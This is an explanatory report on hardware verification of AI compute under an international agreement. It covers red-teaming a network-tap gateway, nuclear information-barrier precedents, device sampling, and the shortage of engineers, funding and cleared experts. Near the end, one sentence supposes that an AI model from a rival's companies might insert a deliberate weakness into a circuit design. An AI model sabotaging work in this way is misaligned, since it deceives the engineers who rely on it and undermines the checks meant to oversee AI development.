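Cankaya and colleagues want specialists in both computer security and physical security to attack their gateway. The prover and the verifier fear different attacks, so the test needs two teams. One team plays the prover and tries to send data past the gateway without leaving a record, while the other plays the verifier and tries to learn more about the prover's data than the hashes reveal. Each team should have the full design, several devices it can destroy, and the same access to the building as the party it represents.

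If a team with $2 million and six months fails to break the gateway, that shows only that the gateway resisted that team for that long. A state could spend a hundred times as much. The team's budget is also a poor guide to what an attack will cost later. The TEE.fail attack, for example, cost less than a hundredth of an earlier estimate. A record of how far each attempt got and what stopped it is more informative than the budget, because an attack that failed for lack of a cheap component will soon succeed.

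The engineers can also test the team by planting flaws in the device. If the team finds eight of ten planted flaws and four that nobody knew about, it has probably found about 80% of the real flaws too, which suggests that roughly one remains. This estimate assumes that the planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones, but flaws that subtle are hard to invent. After each round of repairs, the engineers have to repeat the earlier measurements, because a change that closes a leak may slow the gateway down or cause new false alarms.

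### When rivals must both believe the result

A certificate from a laboratory in either the United States or China would not reassure the other country's government. A neutral institute could certify the equipment instead. Baker and colleagues expect provers to trust a third party's good faith more readily, but warn that it may take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state. Alternatively, the two countries could build and test the equipment together.

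People working on nuclear disarmament have tried to build devices that verify a claim without revealing secrets. An inspector confirming that an object is a nuclear warhead needs to measure its radiation, but detailed measurements would reveal how the weapon works. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurements and displays only whether the object passes. The owner must trust that the device won't leak the measurements, and the inspector must trust that its result is correct.

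Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, decided to develop such a device together. According to the UK-Norway Initiative (2012), the two countries made contact in 2006 and began research in 2007. They also worked on managed access, the procedures that let inspectors into a secret site without showing them everything. To avoid handling weapons material, the team tested the barrier with cobalt-60, a radioactive substance that reveals nothing about warheads. Engineers testing a network tap could likewise use a public AI model and invented customer requests, so that neither side would risk a secret while the equipment was unproven.

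The partners also studied how people come to trust an inspection. *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* reports six exercises designed with King's College London, whose participants came from universities in six countries, including Russia and the United States. The exercises are encouraging, but they are weak evidence for AI because the participants had no real weapons to protect and Britain and Norway were allies. The Trilateral Initiative was a harder test. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on an information barrier, but the initiative ended without the inspections it was meant to make possible. After 15 years of joint work on verifying warheads, even Britain and the United States described their results as a basis for developing more advanced equipment.

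AI verification has an advantage over this work because much of its equipment is cheap enough to destroy. Baker and colleagues propose that the parties agree on one simple, open design, supervise its manufacture and take apart a random sample. Suppose the manufacturer delivers ten supposedly identical recording devices, the two sides draw one by lot to install, and the side that distrusts the manufacturer dismantles the other nine. If dismantling a device reveals any alteration, a manufacturer that has altered one device has a 10% chance of getting it installed and a 90% chance of being caught. A manufacturer that has altered two or more is certain to be caught. At $4,000 per device, the nine dismantled devices cost $36,000 per installation.

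Cankaya and colleagues avoid most of this by letting each side supply and test its own processors. The two sides then need joint tests only for the splitters, the cables and how the parts work together. They would still have to decide how to handle any flaw the tests uncover. Publishing it helps everyone repair the device, but also lets a cheater exploit the flaw until then. Baker and colleagues suggest opening some details to public scrutiny and keeping others confidential, so that a cheater can never be sure of knowing every check. In a joint test, however, both sides learn of a flaw at the same time. They could agree beforehand to stop relying on the device and send inspectors to the site until it is repaired.

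## Why skilled people are scarce

Building and testing even one network tap takes engineers who can design fast circuits, work with optical fiber and devise cryptographic protocols, and others who can attack the finished tap. People skilled in infrastructure, verification and hardware are said to be the scarcest in AI safety and governance, but this claim has no clear source, and nobody appears to have published a count of vacancies or applicants that supports it.

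The closest published statements are about AI governance more broadly. *Technical governance*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes "far more roles open than people qualified to fill them", but this refers to technical roles across all AI policy work, and it gives no figures. It does name hardware and information security as areas where deep expertise is unusually valuable. *Some talent needs in AI governance* (2023), based on interviews with a small number of people who were hiring, also listed hardware engineering as a useful skill, but it described technical researchers who can work on poorly defined questions as especially undersupplied.

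Ranking the shortages would require counting the vacancies and qualified applicants in each speciality. Three vacancies with no qualified applicants are a worse shortage than thirty vacancies with twenty qualified applicants. The available evidence is headcounts, job advertisements and interviews, which don't provide these counts.

### How many people do the work

The most detailed headcount is by Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, she chose five neglected security problems, listed the organisations working on them and estimated how many people at each one contribute. She put the total at about 120 people, or the equivalent of 40 to 60 working full time. Her table divides the first problem, protecting AI models, into theft and sabotage:

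| Work | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|
| Protecting model weights and algorithms from theft | 30–40 |
| Protecting training data and development from sabotage | 30–50 |
| Verifying training and inference in data centers | 20–30 |
| Preventing misuse, partly with mechanisms such as FlexHEG | 2–10 |
| Limiting what AI systems can do when they work inside an AI company | 5–15 |
| Detecting and stopping AI systems that act without permission | 1–5 |

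The ranges add up to 88–150, and the midpoint of 119 matches her total. If the 20–30 contributors to compute verification divide their time as the whole group does, they are equivalent to 7–15 full-time workers.

That is few compared with the 150–200 people Chaver counts in critical infrastructure security, but three areas in the table have even fewer. Her figures better support the narrower claim that hardly anyone is building mechanisms into the chips. She counts at most ten people working on preventing misuse, and that row also includes work unrelated to hardware, such as checking customers' identities.

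Chaver calls her investigation relatively shallow and says she probably missed independent and unpublished research. She also counted only people whose work addresses existential risk, which would leave out most security engineers at companies such as Nvidia and Intel. The low headcount may also reflect a lack of money to employ qualified people rather than a shortage of skills.

In mid-2023 Erich Grunewald made a similar count for 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware* by asking around and tallying the people he knew of. He found 10–20 full-time equivalents working on compute governance, excluding people who forecast AI progress. The two counts cover different work, so comparing them does not show how fast the field has grown. Grunewald was unsure whether the field needed many more hardware experts or only a few. Some subjects had no expert among the people working on existential risk, so a single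 recruit could make a large difference.

Events in 2026 suggest that interest is growing. In April, about 40 people met in Berkeley, California, for a verification workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. The AViD workshop in May was more than twice as large. But one participant in the April workshop described the field as tiny and short of talent and funding. The participant's list of the engineers it needs includes specialists in FPGAs, data center networks, silicon photonics (optical components built on chips), analog circuits, cryptography, formal verification, machine-learning systems and hardware security, as well as people who build hardware for high-frequency trading. The field also needs veterans of arms control and people who know China's AI industry.

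This list is an appeal for recruits and doesn't give the number of openings in any trade, but it largely agrees with Chaver's. She considers the scarcest people to be mid-career security engineers from AI companies, large cloud companies or national security; people with deep experience of AI infrastructure and hardware; and people who can write standards or persuade governments and industry to adopt them.

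### Job postings and interviews

An analysis of 3,654 postings on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026 gives a rough picture of demand for skills in AI safety and security. The board labels each job with the main skills it requires. Research was the most common skill, listed in 43% of postings, while information security was listed in 18.7%. At six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, information security was the most common skill, listed in 48.7% of postings, compared with about 12% at all other employers.

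The board has no label for hardware or verification, so the analysis cannot show how many employers were hiring for either. It also doesn't show how many qualified people applied. Employers fill many senior jobs without advertising them, and some of the advertised jobs appear more than once.

In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety for MATS Research, a nonprofit that runs a research fellowship. The interviewees described a general lack of senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so organisations hire people who need little supervision, even when they have money for more staff. The published findings do not single out hardware. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also found that employers mainly want people who can lead work independently.

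These interviews are weak evidence against a shortage of hardware skills in particular. MATS Research focused on technical AI safety, where few organisations are likely to build equipment, and it describes its findings as impressions rather than a quantitative study. A hardware company might have given different answers.

Other parts of the field also have shortages. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of the posts and documents its author could find from about three years, reports that senior operations staff and research managers are hard to find. It also counts only a few dozen people worldwide who decide on AI safety grants, too few for the field's needs. It concludes only that AI security might need more people.

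The evidence indicates that experienced people are scarce throughout AI safety, and that verification is a small area with almost nobody in some specialities. Verification may have the worst shortage, but nobody has shown this.

### What each trade contributes

| Trade | Task in verification | Typical employers |
|---|---|---|
| FPGA engineering | designing circuits that hash traffic as fast as it arrives | trading firms, telecom and defense companies |
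| Optical networking | copying the light in a cable without making the link unreliable | cloud companies, makers of network equipment |
| Anti-tamper engineering | designing enclosures that detect a drill but let heat out | makers of payment terminals and security modules |
| Cryptography | designing commitments and proofs, and determining what they reveal | universities, software companies |
| Machine-learning systems | recording AI workloads so that someone else can repeat them exactly | AI companies |
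| Standards writing | turning a working method into requirements that a law can cite | manufacturers, government institutes |

Standards writing is also needed, because the other trades' work cannot become law without it. Aarne points out that much of the technology for attestation and physical security already exists in some form but has no standard yet.

A rule can also fail because its definitions are badly chosen. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips above a certain performance level. 80,000 Hours recounts that within months Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip of the same design, with one specification changed just enough to bring it under the limit. An engineer who knew which specifications Nvidia could easily change might have foreseen this.

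### Skills that rarely occur together

Skilled people are scarce partly because the work combines subjects that people usually learn separately. In its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, describes hardware security, cryptography, AI safety, machine learning and government as fields that "don't typically interact".

An FPGA engineer choosing a hash function for a network tap might pick one that is fast but insecure, while a cryptographer might pick one that is secure but too slow for the link. Even on a team with both, each has to understand enough of the other's work to notice the conflict.

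Employers in the wider field often want a combination of skills too. Of the 683 job postings that required information security, 34% also required software engineering and 28% also required research. Nobody has counted how many people have these combinations.

### Training for the wrong jobs

The AI safety field trains many people, but few of them for this work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. Many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The review found very few programs that train people in AI security. Most fellows are junior researchers who still need a mentor when they finish.

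A shortage of mentors would soon limit any expansion of fellowships in verification. If each of the 20–30 people in Chaver's count took on two fellows a year, they could train 40 to 60, or roughly 2–3% of the number who complete research fellowships. The mentors would also have less time for their own work.

Hardware skills take longer to acquire than a fellowship lasts. Grunewald writes that the expertise most needed comes only after years of studying or working with hardware. Recruiting experienced engineers and teaching them about AI governance should therefore be faster than training AI researchers as hardware engineers.

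### Competition for engineers

Experienced engineers have other offers. Longview Philanthropy notes that AI companies, which already advertise heavily for information security, are also hiring for hardware security to protect their model weights. Chip companies need the same people to secure their products. 80,000 Hours says that AI companies pay technical staff much more than governments, think tanks or other policy organisations do, and that the gap widens with seniority. The mid-career engineers Chaver wants would therefore take the largest pay cuts if they moved.

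Security engineers are also scarce outside AI. The *2026 State of Tech Talent Europe Report* (Gerosa and Lawson, 2026) puts understaffing in cybersecurity at 48% in Europe, 14 percentage points higher than in the rest of the world. Most cybersecurity jobs have little to do with chips, so the figure reflects general competition for security staff more than the supply of hardware specialists.

An engineer who joins an AI company may still contribute to verification, because some of the equipment that protects weights is also useful to a verifier. But the company decides what its engineers work on, and it has less reason to pay for equipment that lets outsiders check its claims.

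### Few employers and little equipment

An engineer who accepts lower pay may still struggle to find a job. Chaver finds that policy research organisations such as RAND and IAPS are well established, but that there are often no organisations to build what they propose. She mentions two that do exist, Amodo Design, a consultancy that builds prototypes to a client's specification, and Irregular, which develops and sells security technology.

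A shortage of jobs may partly explain the shortage of skilled people. If there are few verification jobs for FPGA engineers, most FPGA engineers will never hear of the field, and a funder who sees few applicants may conclude that the talent doesn't exist. Funding several years of salaries would help show whether the lack of jobs or the lack of people is the larger problem.

Getting equipment is another obstacle for researchers outside industry. They can rent accelerators through a cloud service, but the cloud company won't let them open the servers, drill into an enclosure or splice a splitter into the cables. At the $4 million per rack that MIRI assumes, buying two racks would use up most of a $10 million grant.

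Some of the work needs much less expertise. Engineers at the April workshop were increasingly interested in small demonstrations because they can buy the parts off the shelf and still learn something relevant to a treaty. Network cards with their own processors are easier to experiment with than FPGAs, but less secure. A team could start with the cards and hire an FPGA engineer once the basic design works.

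### Security clearance

Security clearance requirements close some government work to most of the people who could do it. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material can take six months to over a year. Only US citizens can get these clearances, which excludes a significant share of AI experts working in the United States. Even the faster routes into federal jobs routinely take three to six months.

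Rules on conflicts of interest discourage others. Many AI experts own shares or options in their employers, and selling them for a short government appointment is unattractive. The rules may also restrict their work long after the appointment ends.

The institute was studying how the government could recruit experts in an AI emergency, and an agreement on AI might create a similar rush for inspectors and engineers. Security clearances explain much less of the present shortage, since the research on taps, enclosures and recomputation is mostly public. They matter more for red teams, because Chaver wants people who can attack equipment as skillfully as a state could, and many of them work for intelligence agencies.

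A treaty would also need engineers on both sides, since each government would have to examine the other's equipment. Participants in the April workshop believed that mainland China had essentially no community working on treaty verification, though they were judging from outside and could not see secret work. American engineers could not fill that gap, because the Chinese government would have no reason to trust them.

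### Money and remedies

Longview Philanthropy expected to award between $2 million and $10 million through its call for proposals, which closed in June 2025. It sought workshops, attacks on current security features, enclosures that fit existing Nvidia GPUs, and prototypes of mechanisms such as location checks and bandwidth limiters.

It also considered funding a new organisation that would employ its own engineers to build FlexHEG and have working devices within two to three years. The first grant for that organisation alone could have been between $2 million and $10 million, as much as the whole call. At $250,000 per engineer per year, including overheads, $10 million pays for about 13 engineers for three years. That would be a large addition to the 7–15 full-time workers estimated above, but a small team for designing a security processor, its firmware and its enclosure.

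The call addressed some causes of the shortage. Longview Philanthropy offered to help applicants find collaborators, so an engineer without a complete team could still apply. It was also willing to fund competitions to break the equipment, which would let specialists contribute for a few weeks without leaving their jobs. Grunewald similarly suggests that hardware experts in industry advise policy researchers part-time.

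Coefficient Giving pays for people to change careers and funds new organisations. Chaver hopes for more startups because they have to find customers, which encourages adoption as well as development. But she warns that buyers today may want much less protection than a model needs to be secure against a state. A startup that builds what its customers want could end up with a useful commercial product that a treaty's verifier could not rely on.

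The systems security track described in MATS Research's *Systems Security* is one of the more direct routes into this field for people who already have technical skills. Applicants need fluency in at least one area such as cryptography, chips, FPGAs or embedded systems, and machine learning experience is welcome but not required. Past participants have come from chip design, government security work and hacking competitions. Projects include designing ways to verify compute use, helping to build a prototype data center protected against the most capable states, and looking for hidden communication channels in GPUs, power supplies and cooling equipment.

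The fellowship that starts in January 2027 lasts 12 weeks and provides a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals and, in technical tracks, up to $16,000 a month for computing, according to MATS Research. A student could afford to take it, but a mid-career engineer with a family would have to leave a well-paid job for three months without knowing whether they would find another. Employers in the MATS interviews also said that three months is often too short to tell whether someone can do research independently. For senior engineers, a guaranteed job of two or three years might work better than another fellowship.

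Governments could prepare for a sudden need for experts. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends a national reserve of technical experts who would obtain clearances in advance, keep their ordinary jobs and train together regularly. It also suggests contracts that keep experts on call. Both measures would save time in an emergency, but they rely on existing experts and would increase the supply only if the training brought in new people.

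### Whether AI tools can help

AI systems can already write much of the code that engineers used to write. Some teams at frontier AI companies told MATS Research that their way of working had changed completely in three years. Senior engineers gained the most, because they noticed and corrected badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted poor code that someone later had to rewrite.

Verification would probably follow the same pattern. An AI system could draft a circuit for an FPGA, generate unusual packets to test it and help write a formal proof, so a small group of experts could try more designs. But people would still have to solder, drill, open chips, measure faint signals and judge whether the test covers the attacks a state would try. Each government would also want its own experts to check what an AI system produced, since a model made by the other side's companies might insert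 a deliberate weakness.

AI tools also help attackers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, as one reason future demand for security experts is hard to predict. If AI systems find flaws quickly, a red team can test a device with fewer people, but engineers will have more flaws to repair.

Employers in the MATS interviews expect to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. This could worsen the shortage later, because senior hardware engineers learn much of their trade in junior jobs. An organisation that lets AI tools replace its beginners would save money at first but then have to recruit all its experts from chip and AI companies, which already pay more.
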